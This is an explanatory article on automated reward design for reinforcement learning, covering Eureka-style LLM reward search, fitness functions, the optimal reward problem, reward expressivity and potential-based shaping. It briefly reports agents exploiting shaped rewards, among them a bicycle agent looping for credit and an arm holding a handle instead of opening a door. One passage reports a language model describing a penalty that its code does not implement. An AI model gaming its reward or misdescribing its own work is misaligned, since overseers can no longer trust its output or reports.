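# Why automated reward design needs a success measure, and where that measure comes from

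## How automated reward search uses a success measure

In automated reward design, a program writes the reward function, the code that gives a learning agent a number at every step to show how well it is doing. Since about 2023 that program has usually been a large language model. The best-known system is *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023). Eureka and its successors write many candidate reward functions, train an agent on each and keep the candidate whose agent performs best. Somebody has to supply the success measure used to compare the agents before the search begins. Researchers also call this measure the fitness function, or F.

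### Learning from a reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot arm, a character in a game, or a satellite passing data to its neighbours, learns by trial and error. At every step the agent receives a description of its situation (the state) and chooses an action, and the situation changes. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, nowadays nearly always a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs an action. After each action the reward function returns a number. Training adjusts the network to maximize the return, which is the sum of these numbers over a whole attempt. Later rewards usually count a little less than earlier ones, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number just below 1.

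Robots mostly do this learning in a simulator, a program that computes how bodies move and collide. A simulated arm can fail millions of times without breaking anything, and a graphics processor can run thousands of copies of it at once.

Suppose the arm has to open a cabinet door. The obvious reward is 1 when the door is open and 0 otherwise. This reward is sparse, meaning that it is zero almost everywhere. A new policy moves more or less at random and will almost never open the door, so nearly every attempt has a total reward, or return, of zero. The training algorithm therefore cannot distinguish a near miss from random motion far from the door. A shaped reward also gives credit for progress, with some for bringing the hand close to the handle, more for closing the fingers on it, and more still the further the door moves. Small improvements now change the return, so the algorithm can build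 on them.

In *R2E*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on a standard simulated version of this task and scored them from 0 to 1 by whether the door opened. Policies trained on the sparse signal scored 0.00. Those trained on the shaped reward written by the benchmark's designers scored 0.12, which is still poor.

Shaped rewards are hard to design by hand, which may be why people wanted to automate the job. A shaped reward has several terms, each with a weight, and the weights interact. If the reward for holding the handle is too large, the arm may learn to hold it and stay there. Designers find such faults by training a policy, watching it, changing the reward and training again. Ma and colleagues cite a survey of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners in which 92% said they design rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said the rewards they end up with are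 not the best possible.

### The Eureka loop

Eureka uses a language model to do the trial and error of reward design. The paper's pseudocode lists what the search needs before it can start: a task description, the environment code, a language model that can write programs, the fitness function F, and an initial prompt.

For the cabinet, the task description is a single line from the benchmark, "To open the cabinet door". The environment code is the part of the simulator's source code that shows which quantities a reward function can read, such as the position of the gripper or the door handle. A script removes the rest, including any reward that came with the task. The main experiments used a March 2023 version of GPT-4 as the language model. The initial prompt is generic. It gives the model the role of a reward engineer and instructions to write a function that uses the environment's variables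 and returns the total reward and its separate components.

For the cabinet task, F returns 1 if the position of the cabinet's joint exceeds 0.39 and 0 otherwise. The measures for the other tasks are similarly short. Ma and colleagues treat F as a black box, so the search can submit a trained policy and get a score, but it cannot see how F computes that score.

With these inputs in place, each iteration runs as follows.

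1. **Writing.** The language model answers the same prompt 16 times, which yields 16 candidate reward functions. Some contain bugs. In every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 ran.
2. **Training.** For each candidate that runs, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm (proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) trains one policy from scratch in the simulator. This is the inner loop. The policy sees only the candidate reward and never F.
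3. **Scoring.** F scores each finished policy. The pseudocode abbreviates this to F(R), but F does not read the reward R. The abbreviation stands for training a policy on R and then measuring the policy.
4. **Selection.** The candidate with the highest score wins the iteration. It also becomes the best reward of the whole run if it beats the previous holder.
5. **Summary.** A script turns the winner's training record into text and adds it to the prompt, along with the winning code. The model then writes 16 new candidates that try to improve on it.

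One run has five iterations, and Ma and colleagues made five independent runs per task to lower the risk of getting stuck with a mediocre line of candidates. Each task therefore has 400 candidates (16 per iteration × 5 iterations × 5 runs), and every candidate whose code works needs its own trained policy. This outer loop is practical only because the simulator is fast. One run took less than a day on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors.

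Candidates that look equally sensible can produce policies with very different success rates. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study of these search methods, follows one iteration of Eureka, this time with eight candidates, on a task in which a robot arm presses a button. All eight passed the checks for coding errors, but the policy trained on the best one pressed the button in 89% of attempts and the policy trained on the worst never did. Someone reading the code could hardly have predicted this difference, so the search trains a policy for each candidate and uses F to choose among them.

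The text summary, which Ma and colleagues call reward reflection, lists the values of F and every reward component at intervals during training, with the maximum, mean and minimum of each. The prompt then gives advice on how to read the numbers. If the success rate stays near zero, the model should rewrite the entire reward. If a component barely changes during training, the model should rescale, rewrite or drop it. Only the winning reward from the latest round and its summary stay in the prompt, so the model has no record of earlier rounds.

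In one published exchange, a simulated hand has to turn an object to a target orientation, and F counts how many targets in a row it reaches. The first iteration's reward had a single term, for closeness to the target orientation. According to the summary, that term levelled off early at around 0.34 while F kept climbing, to a maximum of 9.29. The model then added a second term, which it described as a penalty for large angular velocities. In the code, however, the penalty is largest just above a threshold speed and fades almost to nothing a little beyond it, so fast spins are barely penalized. F still rose to 10.43, and the selection rule considers only F. No step in the loop compares a reward's code with the model's description of it.

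One of Eureka's final rewards for the cabinet task has three terms. The first grows as the gripper nears the handle, the second grows as both fingers close in on it, and the third grows exponentially as the door opens. The first two never exceed 1, while the third rises from 1 when the door is shut to about 2,400 when the joint reaches 0.39, so it dominates once the door begins to move. The number 0.39 does not appear in the reward's code. This reward correlates negatively (−0.30) with the one the benchmark's designers wrote, which means it tended to be higher where theirs was lower, and it produced much better policies as measured by F.

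### Where F acts

The procedure uses F to pick the best candidate reward, both within each iteration and over the whole search. F is part of the feedback the language model uses to write its next attempt. Ma and colleagues also report their results in terms of F.

F is least sufficient when used as feedback. Ma and colleagues point out that a single score for a whole policy doesn't show why a reward worked or failed. When they removed the component statistics from the summary and left only F's values, the average normalised score fell by 28.6% on the tasks that come with the Isaac Gym simulator. Iteration also mattered, since writing 32 candidates at once with no feedback gave worse rewards than two rounds of 16. The component statistics therefore help guide the model, but even the version without them kept F in the prompt and used it to judge the candidates.

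For the reported results, each winning reward went through five fresh training runs. Ma and colleagues took the highest F value among ten checkpoints of each run and averaged the five. On the 20 tasks for a pair of robot hands, which come from a benchmark called Bi-DexHands, F is a yes-or-no test and the figures are success rates. On the nine Isaac Gym tasks F comes in different units, such as a speed, a distance or a length of time, so the paper uses a "human normalised score":

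(Method − Sparse) / |Human − Sparse|

In the formula, "Method" is the F value of a policy trained on the generated reward, "Human" is that of a policy trained on the benchmark designers' shaped reward, and "Sparse" is that of a policy trained directly on F. A result of 0 means the generated reward did no better than training on F, and 1 means it matched the human reward. The cabinet reward above scored 11.98. To keep such outliers from dominating the average, Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to the range from 0 to 3 before averaging across tasks.

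Eureka (2023) used numerical success measures to compare its rewards with human-written ones. It reported outperforming the human reward on 83% of 29 tasks, which covered ten kinds of robot, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The more detailed results put Eureka level with or above the human reward on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed ones. That is 24 of 29, or 83%, so the headline figure seems to count draws as wins. The paper's main demonstration, a simulated hand that repeatedly spins a pen, also used a numerical test, which counted a target pose as reached once the difference from it fell below a threshold.

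"Outperformed" therefore means that policies trained on Eureka's rewards got higher values of F. This comparison favors Eureka in one respect, because the search had already used F to choose Eureka's rewards. However, the training algorithm's settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which handicaps Eureka.

The search automates the reward but not F. No language model wrote or revised any of the 29 fitness functions, and the search could not have started without them. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), which adapts Eureka for robots that have no benchmark yet, notes that the original experiments relied on existing environments and fitness functions. In its version, an AI agent must build the task environment and an evaluator before the reward search can begin.

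### Search systems since Eureka

Later systems have outscored Eureka by improving the search, while F has kept the same role. When Chang and colleagues reran Eureka with a newer language model on six Isaac Gym tasks, it averaged 1.46 on the human normalised scale, against 2.15 for the later RF-Agent and 2.49 for their own system. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a tree search instead of always building on the latest winner, and its F is an evaluation metric, such as the success rate, returned after each training run. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assembles rewards from a pool of reusable parts and scores them with the metrics of Isaac Gym and Bi-DexHands. Chang and colleagues divide the reward writing among three language model roles. They use success rates on Bi-DexHands and task metrics such as forward speed on Isaac Gym, and state that the metric serves only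 to choose among rewards. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) screens candidates before training to save computation. Across 35 tasks, its F scores a policy by the "ground truth reward function", and the success rate also goes into the feedback prompt. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) searches for what the agent observes as well as for its reward, and assumes a success metric over whole attempts. For a four-legged robot under random shoves, success means staying up for 500 steps while its body drifts less than 10 cm on average. For a robot arm following a moving point, it means a mean error below 2 cm. *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks* (Casas, da Fonseca and Astudillo, 2026) applies the approach outside robotics,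 with an F based on network performance. Its search stops as soon as a candidate delivers more data per second than the expert-designed reward.

The satellite case also shows that the ranking of rewards can depend on the conditions under which F is measured. The search stopped in its third iteration, after training runs that covered 0.2 seconds of simulated traffic. In a longer test of 12 seconds, the expert reward was ahead again, at about 1,452 megabits per second against 1,410 and 1,324 for the two generated rewards. The results varied widely from run to run, so the difference may be partly noise.

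*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* sorts twelve published search methods by how they rank their candidates. Eight rank by the benchmark's own score, including REvolve, which originally relied on people's preferences between videos but appears there in its automated form. A ninth, CARD, shows the score to the language model but does not rank by it. The other three use no benchmark score and rely on the judgement of other models or on a person's written comments.

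This reliance on F raises three questions. The first is why a reward is needed at all, if F already measures success and the policy could train on it directly. The 0.00 on the cabinet task suggests an answer but does not explain it. The second is where F comes from. Benchmarks supplied it in most of the experiments above, but a new task has no benchmark. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which reports on reward search for a racing game, argues that such metrics are not always available and that designing one is not necessarily simpler than designing the reward. If that is right, it raises a third, harder question, which is whether automated reward design has made it any easier to specify what an agent should do or has only moved the specification from the reward into F.

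## Fitness functions and reward functions are different objects

A reward function assigns a number to a single step and guides learning, while a fitness function F assigns one number to a whole policy and is used to judge the result. Training a policy directly on F treats the fitness function as a reward, and in some benchmarks the same few lines of code serve as both. Researchers separated the two in 2009, long before language models wrote rewards, and their work helps explain when a separate reward is worth having.

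### The reward design problem

Ma and colleagues define the problem that Eureka solves as a *reward design problem*, which has four parts.

- **M** is the world model. It consists of the possible states, the possible actions and the rule by which actions change the state. For a simulated robot, M is the simulator without any reward.
- **𝓡** is the set of reward functions the search may choose from. In Eureka it contains any reward a language model can write as code. In older work it was often a few thousand combinations of numbers.
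- **A** is the learning algorithm. It takes a reward R, trains in M, and outputs a policy, written A(R). In Eureka, A is PPO with its settings and its training budget.
- **F** is the fitness function, which the search can only query with finished policies.

The goal is the reward whose trained policy has the highest fitness:

R* = argmax over R in 𝓡 of F(A(R))

Here "argmax" means the choice that makes the expression largest. Running A is itself an optimisation, because training looks for the policy π with the highest expected return:

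A(R) ≈ argmax over π of the average of R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

In this formula, s₀ and a₀ are the state and action at the first step, and so on. The outer maximisation varies the reward to maximise F. For each candidate reward, the inner one varies the policy to maximise the return under that reward.

The relation is only approximate (≈) because A is a particular program with a finite training budget, and it may stop far from the best policy for R. A reward that works well with PPO after an hour of training may work badly with another algorithm or a shorter run, so the best reward for a task depends on the learner. Computing each value of F(A(R)) also takes a whole training run. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a way to reduce this computation by using the agent's experience to adjust the reward gradually during its lifetime.

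### The hungry-thirsty world

The definition comes from research on motivation in animals. Psychologists had long used reinforcement learning as a model of how animals learn, but the model doesn't explain where the reward comes from. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) proposed an evolutionary answer. Fitness, which in nature means roughly reproductive success, is a score for a whole life, so an animal cannot learn from it moment by moment. Animals learn from reward signals instead, and evolution selects the signals that produce the fittest animals.

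In their formal version, an agent with a given reward function learns in an environment drawn at random from some collection. F scores the agent's history h, a record of everything that happens while it learns, and the optimal reward function is the one with the highest average F over the collection. Unlike Eureka's F, which scores only trained policies, this F covers the agent's early, unskilled behavior as well as its later, skilled behavior. A reward that leads to quick learning therefore scores higher than one that leads to the same policy slowly.

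Singh and his co-authors illustrated the definition with a simulated six-by-six grid, divided by walls into four rooms. Food is in one corner and water in another, and these corners vary between environments. At each step the agent can move, eat or drink. Eating makes it not hungry for one step. Drinking makes it not thirsty, and at each later step it becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1. A thirsty agent cannot eat. F counts the steps on which the agent is not hungry over a life of 75,000 steps, so drinking does not itself add to F.

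The agent's reward depends on two facts only, whether it is hungry and whether it is thirsty. A reward function is therefore a set of four numbers between −1 and 1, one for each combination. Singh and his co-authors tried 3,240 such sets. Some simply translated F, with one value for being not hungry and another for everything else. The fittest agents had this reward instead:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
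|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The large numbers in the bottom row reward eating, as F does. The agent spends nearly all its time in the top row, where it is hungry. There it loses 0.05 per step if it is thirsty and only 0.01 if it is not, so the reward favours drinking by 0.04 per step, although F does not count water.

The agent can eat only after it has found the water, drunk, and crossed the grid to the food before thirst returns. Even on the shortest walk between two corners, which is five moves, it arrives still able to eat only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If its reward only translates F, drinking does not change that reward. The agent uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of the return to expect from each action in each state and corrects one entry after every step, so its estimate of food's value spreads backwards one step at a time, from the food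 to the path and eventually to the water. The extra 0.04 rewards drinking immediately, so the agent can learn the way to the water before it has learned anything about food. It then spends more time able to eat.

Fitness is sensitive to the size of the bonus. Every reward that beat the best translation of F had some penalty for thirst, and fitness peaked when that penalty was 0.04. Some rewards kept the agent free of thirst far more often than the best one did, but those agents ate too little because the reward made drinking too attractive. The search had to find this balance by testing, since neither F nor the rules of the world specifies it.

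The example also shows that a reward can supply information that an agent cannot easily learn. Water matters in every environment, and the best reward reflects this. The corner with the water changes from one environment to the next, and the agent learns its location during its life.

### Why a different reward can help

*The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011), a doctoral dissertation, gives the general form of this idea. In ordinary reinforcement learning, one reward function both evaluates the agent and guides its learning. Sorg uses a separate function for each purpose. The designer's reward, summed over the agent's history, measures how good the behaviour was, and the agent's reward is whatever makes the agent behave well by that measure. For example, a designer who wants a chess program to win may also reward it for capturing the queen, because that happens more often than winning.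 Choosing the agent's reward to maximize the designer's total is the *optimal reward problem*. It is the reward design problem with F written as the sum of the designer's own rewards.

If the designer's own reward is among the candidates, the optimal reward by definition has an expected F at least as high as the designer's. But a search that estimates F from a few noisy runs can still choose a worse reward, as may have happened in the satellite experiment.

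The guarantee does not establish when the optimal reward is strictly better. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that a separate reward helps when the agent is *bounded*, meaning that limits on its computation, memory or knowledge keep it from achieving the best possible result. They tested five cases, four of them in small grid worlds where a simulated bird looks for worms. The designer's reward in these worlds is 1 for each worm eaten and 0 otherwise.

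In the clearest case, the agent is a bird that can plan only d steps ahead. It lives in a grid with three dead-end corridors, and whenever it eats a worm, a new one appears at the end of another corridor. The bird can always see where the worm is, but the worm can be up to eight steps away, so with d below 8 the bird sometimes finds no reward within its horizon and has no basis for choosing a move. Sorg and colleagues searched over rewards that combine eating with a bonus for taking actions the agent has not taken recently in the same place. For every d from 1 to 7, the best such reward beat the designer's reward, and in some cases it improved performance as much as at least two extra steps of planning would. At d = 0 the agent acts randomly whatever its reward, and at d = 8 or more the designer's reward already led to optimal behaviour.

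In the next three experiments, the agent can plan as far ahead as it needs, but its model of the world is faulty. It builds the model by counting what has followed each action, and the model includes an assumption that is false in its world. The table gives the average number of worms eaten per step.

| What the agent gets wrong | Random actions | Designer's reward | Best reward found | Comparison agent without the limit, or one that avoids the trouble spot |
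|---|---|---|---|---|
| It cannot observe the worm until it reaches it, but plans as if it could observe everything that matters | 0.0060 | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| It cannot tell apart two squares in a dark room | 0.0044 | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| It assumes that its movement does not depend on where the worm is, but a fan blows it away from the worm | 0.0018 | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

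In the first row, the agent with the designer's reward did far worse than one that moved at random. Its model predicts worms where it has eaten them before, but the next worm always appears somewhere else, so the agent gets stuck. The best reward put most of its weight on the bonus for actions not taken recently, which sent the agent round the corridors repeatedly. In the dark room, the agent with the designer's reward kept going in and out on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. The best reward there included a penalty for visiting places where the model's predictions had been wrong, and the agent took the long way round. A reward found in the dark room also worked in the windy world (0.0782), so one reward could correct at least these two faults.

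The fifth experiment used a standard problem in which a two-jointed arm must swing its tip above a line. The agent used Q-learning with a coarse approximation of the arm's position and speed. A reward for the height of the tip did better than the designer's penalty for each step taken, except at the coarsest approximation, where the agent could not use the height information.

These experiments show that a different reward can compensate for several kinds of limit. They are weaker evidence of how often it does, because Sorg and colleagues built the four grid worlds to expose the limits and chose reward terms with those limits in mind. The arm is better evidence of how often, because it was an existing test problem.

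Sorg and colleagues also conjectured that a separate reward brings no gain once the agent is unbounded, since such an agent would find the best behaviour under the designer's own reward. They did not prove this in general, but the results of the planning experiment are consistent with it at depths of 8 and above. If they are right, an unbounded learner could train directly on F and would not need a separate reward. If PPO always found the policy with the highest F when training on F, no generated reward could score above 0 on Eureka's human normalised scale, which measures improvement over training on F. Eureka's scores were well above 0 because PPO is a bounded learner.

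An algorithm that eventually reaches the best policy may still count as bounded. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer 2010 paper, Singh, Lewis and colleagues grant that a reward that translates fitness would be enough for an agent with unlimited time, a stable environment and an algorithm sure to converge. But their fitness function F scores the agent's whole life, which is usually too short for it to converge, so F depends more on how fast the agent learns than on the policy it would eventually reach.

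### F compared with the reward, the return and other measures

F can serve as a reward only if it can be given out step by step. This is easy for the cabinet task, where a program can check at every step whether the joint has passed 0.39 and give a reward of 1 if it has. When Ma and colleagues report a policy trained on F, they mean one trained on a step-by-step version like this. Other fitness functions have no natural step-by-step version. For example, an F that returns 1 if the robot succeeds in at least nine out of ten attempts depends on all ten attempts, so it can't be computed from any single step.

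The *return* is easier to confuse with F, because both are single numbers that summarise a long stretch of behaviour. But a return depends on a particular reward function. If a designer multiplies a reward by ten, every return under it is also multiplied by ten, while the best behaviour stays the same. The outer loop therefore cannot rank candidate rewards by their returns and needs a measure that is the same for all of them. The return and F can differ even when F is a simple count, because the return usually discounts later rewards. In the hungry-thirsty world, the agent learns with a discount of 0.99, while F is the undiscounted total over its life.

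The *task description* is less precise than F. "To open the cabinet door" does not specify an angle, so it cannot be used to score a policy. Someone had to choose 0.39, and another person given the same description could have chosen a different number. F includes that choice in a form a computer can apply.

A *reported metric* may use the same formula as F, but F determines which candidates survive, while a metric used only for reporting comes after that choice and doesn't affect it. Eureka used F for both selection and reporting, but in the satellite study the final 12-second test played no part in selection.

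### Tasks that no per-step reward can express

Even an unbounded learner could not always use F as a reward, because some rankings of policies do not correspond to any reward function. Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved this in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) for *Markov* rewards, the standard kind, which depend only on the current step. They separate what a task is from how to express it to a learner, and define a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. For each definition, they found a task and an environment where no Markov reward expresses the task.

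One of their examples is a grid in which the agent should always move in the same direction, so the acceptable policies are always north, always south, always east and always west. If a Markov reward made all four optimal, north and east would both be best moves in every square. A policy that moves north in some squares and east in others would then also be optimal, even though it is not acceptable. This happens because, under a Markov reward, the best action in a state does not depend on what the policy does in other states, while this task requires consistency between them. The task is simple to express as a fitness function F that is 1 for the four acceptable policies and 0 for the rest.

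This matters less for reward search than it may seem, because the search only needs a reward whose trained policy scores well on F. The reward does not have to agree with F about every other policy. For example, a reward of 1 for each move north and 0 for anything else makes north the only best action in every square, so a perfect learner would always move north and F would be 1. F ranks the policy that always moves south equally high and the reward does not, but that disagreement does not matter for the search.

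The mismatch matters when the learner is imperfect. Suppose training ends with a policy that moves north everywhere except in one square on its route. Its return is nearly the highest possible, but its F is 0. A high return therefore does not prove high fitness, even under a reward whose best policy is exactly right, which is a reason to measure F on the trained policy itself.

To estimate how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in very small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no matching reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also gave an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward for a task in a finite environment or reports that none exists. They studied whether a reward can define a task, not whether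 an agent could learn from it in a reasonable time. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) goes beyond counterexamples and derives conditions for deciding when a Markov reward can express a ranking of policies in three classes of task: those with several objectives, those in which risk matters as well as the average result, and modal tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does.

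### Reward search before language models

Singh, Lewis and Barto could search by brute force only because each of their rewards consisted of a few numbers. Later systems searched larger sets of rewards, and each system needed a fitness function.

*Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) replaced the fixed list of numbers with small programs, found by genetic programming, which keeps a population of programs, selects the better ones and varies them to make the next generation. In this respect it is the closest ancestor of Eureka, which uses a language model instead of random variation. Niekum used the hungry-thirsty world and the same F, the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, across environments with different food and water locations. When the evolved program could read only hunger and thirst, the two facts available to the earlier search,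 it produced fitter agents than the best brute-force reward. Access to the agent's position improved the result slightly. Niekum then added up to four variables of random numbers, and the search learned to ignore them with little loss of speed. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010) is a journal article on the approach.

Chiang, Faust and colleagues at Google (2018), in *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, used reward search to train a wheeled robot to drive to a nearby goal or to follow a path around obstacles. People chose the terms of the reward, and the search chose their weights. For driving to a goal, the terms were a constant for each step, the distance to the goal, collisions, turning speed, distance from obstacles, and arrival. The fitness function, which the paper calls the true objective, was much simpler. For driving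 to a goal, it tested whether the robot came within a set distance of the goal, and for path following, it was the share of waypoints reached. Although the task was to reach the goal without collision, collisions are a term in the reward but not in the formula for the true objective.

Once the search had found the best reward weights, Chiang and colleagues fixed the reward and searched for the best neural network size, comparing candidates by return. This comparison is legitimate because all the networks were trained on the same reward, but the second search optimised that reward and no longer the true objective. In new simulated buildings, the resulting policies were 23% more successful than other methods at path following and 26% more successful at reaching goals.

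Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, used the same approach on four standard simulated tasks, including making a humanoid run and making one stand up. They defined a policy's fitness as the average of a metric G over its trajectories, and estimated it from 50 of them. G was the distance travelled or the height reached. Each search trained up to 1,000 agents, each with different weights on the terms of the benchmark's usual reward. With the reward search, one of the two learning algorithms they tried made the running humanoid travel 489% farther than when they tuned only the algorithm's settings.

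They also ran the searches with a different fitness function, the return under the benchmark's usual reward, which experts had tuned by hand. This let them compare two choices of F with the same reward terms. On most tasks, the simple metrics produced policies about as good as those selected on the hand-tuned return, and on the running humanoid they produced agents that travelled further. But the behaviour could look quite different. In their videos, the humanoid selected on the usual return jumped and fell over repeatedly, while the one selected on height rose steadily to just above a kneeling position.

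## Why a success signal often cannot train a policy by itself

A learner with unlimited resources could train directly on F, without a shaped reward. Real algorithms often can't, because the agent succeeds too rarely to learn from its successes. A task simple enough to work out by hand shows how rare success can be.

### A 20-step example

Suppose a task has 20 steps, and at each step the agent chooses between two actions. One is correct and the other ends the attempt. The agent gets a reward of 1 if it completes all 20 steps and 0 otherwise, so the reward is F itself. A new policy acts at random and completes the task with probability (1/2)²⁰, or on average once in 1,048,576 attempts. Until the first success, every attempt returns 0, so the rewards give the training algorithm no information about how to change the policy.

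Now suppose the agent also gets credit for each correct action. A random policy gets the first step right half the time, so the agent learns that step within a few attempts. After that it reaches the second step almost every time and learns it the same way. If each step takes about ten attempts to learn, the agent can do the whole task after about 200.

Credit at each step helps with *exploration*, trying enough behaviours to find one that works, and with *credit assignment*, working out which actions led to the result. Without it, an agent that makes six correct choices and fails at step 7 gets the same 0 as an agent that fails immediately. If an agent succeeds at a 20-step task while also moving a second, useless arm at every step, the success rewards 20 choices that mattered and 20 that did not, and the agent needs more successes to tell them apart. Credit at each step narrows the search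 to the choices the agent has just made.

The success rate also rises very unevenly as the policy improves. A policy that picks the correct action 70% of the time completes the task about once in 1,250 attempts. At 90% it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 36% of the time. F therefore gives almost no feedback on early improvements and a lot on later ones.

Fast simulators only partly make up for this. A random attempt in the example lasts two steps on average. Sarukkai, Shacklett and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions*, trained each policy for 100 million simulated steps. That would allow about 50 million random attempts at the 20-step task, of which about 48 would succeed, and this may be enough to start learning. If the task had 40 steps, the same amount of simulation would almost certainly produce no successes. Each step added to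 the task doubles the simulation needed to get the same number of successes.

### Credit that leaves the best policy unchanged

Extra credit can also change which behaviour is best. Suppose an arm gets 0.5 for every step its hand is on the cabinet handle, and 10 when the door opens, which ends the attempt. If an attempt can last 100 steps, an arm that holds the handle without pulling can collect almost 50, while one that opens the door promptly gets little more than 10, so a perfect learner would keep the door shut. In a well-known case from 1998, an agent learning to ride a bicycle got credit for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the credit over and over.

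Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of credit that avoids this problem, called *potential-based shaping*. It adds the following bonus to the reward at each step:

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before an action, s′ is the state after it, and γ is the discount used in the return. Φ is the *potential*, any function the designer chooses that gives every state a number. For the cabinet, Φ could rise as the hand gets closer to the handle. Moving closer would then earn a bonus, moving away would bring a penalty of about the same size, and staying still would earn almost nothing.

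To see why this leaves the best policy unchanged, add up the bonuses over an attempt that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, discounting each one as the return does:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. If Φ is 0 once the attempt has ended, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the attempt started. The bonus therefore shifts every policy's return by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. The cyclist would also gain nothing by riding in a loop, because the potential is the same at the start and end of the lap, and without discounting the bonuses add up to zero.

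The 20-step task shows how the bonus can still speed up learning. Suppose Φ is the number of correct steps so far and there is no discounting. After k correct steps, another correct action earns 1 and a wrong one loses k, because the potential falls to zero when the attempt ends. The bonuses add up to zero over any attempt, but an algorithm such as Q-learning values an action by its immediate reward plus an estimate of what will follow, and early in training that estimate is close to zero. At the first step, the correct action gets a value of about 1 and the wrong one about 0, so the agent learns the difference quickly and moves on to the next step. Once the estimates include the loss at the end, the bonuses cancel out, but by then the agent has reached the goal and can learn from the real reward.

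The speed-up depends on this use of estimates. If an algorithm judged actions only by the full return that followed them, the bonus would, on average, change the return of every action available in a state by the same amount. Relatedly, Niekum writes that an agent can "learn away" shaping rewards of this kind, and notes that later work proved them equivalent to giving the learner better initial estimates.

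*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any added reward without the potential-based form may lead to a worse policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. (Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is also safe.) Ng and his co-authors trace some well-known failures of shaping to such bonuses.

According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a case study on a running humanoid robot, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on shaping that is simpler than potential-based shaping but can change the best policy. Rewards written by language models can also change it. Eureka's prompts give general advice on scaling and formatting and do not require a potential. Its reward for the cabinet task gives credit for the hand's closeness to the handle on every step, whereas a potential-based bonus would give credit only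 for getting closer.

Niekum sees this freedom as an advantage because a searched reward can define a new problem that is easier to solve and has a solution close to the original's, as the thirst penalty does in the hungry-thirsty world. But no theorem then connects the best policy under the new reward with the original task, so the search needs F to check the trained policy, and any flaw in F makes that check less reliable.

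### What happens when a policy trains on F

Gao and colleagues repeated Eureka's "Sparse" baseline, which trains the policy on F itself, on seven of the Isaac Gym tasks. The table compares this baseline with the benchmark's own shaped reward and with the reward Eureka found in their runs with GPT-4o. Every figure is a value of F, and higher is better.

| Task | What F measures | Trained on F | Benchmark's reward | Eureka's reward |
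|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged "ant" runs | Forward speed | 0.14 | 6.75 | 5.77 |
| Robot dog follows speed commands | Error in speed, as a negative number | −2.05 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Humanoid runs | Forward speed | 3.01 | 5.89 | 5.44 |
| Quadcopter hovers at a point | Distance from the point, as a negative number | −1.35 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| Allegro hand turns an object | Target orientations reached in a row | 0.03 | 11.41 | 22.55 |
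| Shadow hand turns an object | Target orientations reached in a row | 0.04 | 8.56 | 12.27 |
| Arm opens a cabinet door | Whether the door is open | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.52 |

Training on F gave the worst result in every row. The two hands rarely reached even one target, as we would expect from the 20-step example.

The name "Sparse" fits only the last three tasks. In the other four, F changes at every step, so the agent doesn't have to wait for a rare success, but the ant still learned almost nothing from it. Gao and colleagues say that evaluation metrics are hard to learn from because they are either sparse or one-dimensional. The ant has to coordinate eight joints, and F rewards only the resulting speed. Dense feedback is therefore not always enough, and a shaped reward may also need separate terms for the skills that success depends on.

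The exact figures depend on the setup. Chang and colleagues ran the same baseline on six of these tasks and got 1.00 for the ant and −0.34 for the quadcopter, both much better than in the table. Their benchmark rewards still scored far better, at 6.33 and −0.09.

Sarukkai and colleagues found that training on the success signal alone gave poor policies for most of the 20 two-handed tasks, where F is a yes-or-no test. In the hardest task, each hand has to throw an object to the other at the same time. The success signal, the benchmark's shaped reward and Eureka's reward all stayed at or near zero on it, even with two billion simulated steps.

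### When a sparse signal is enough

These results come from standard PPO, starting with an untrained policy. Several other approaches have trained policies on sparse signals by making success more common or by learning more from failure.

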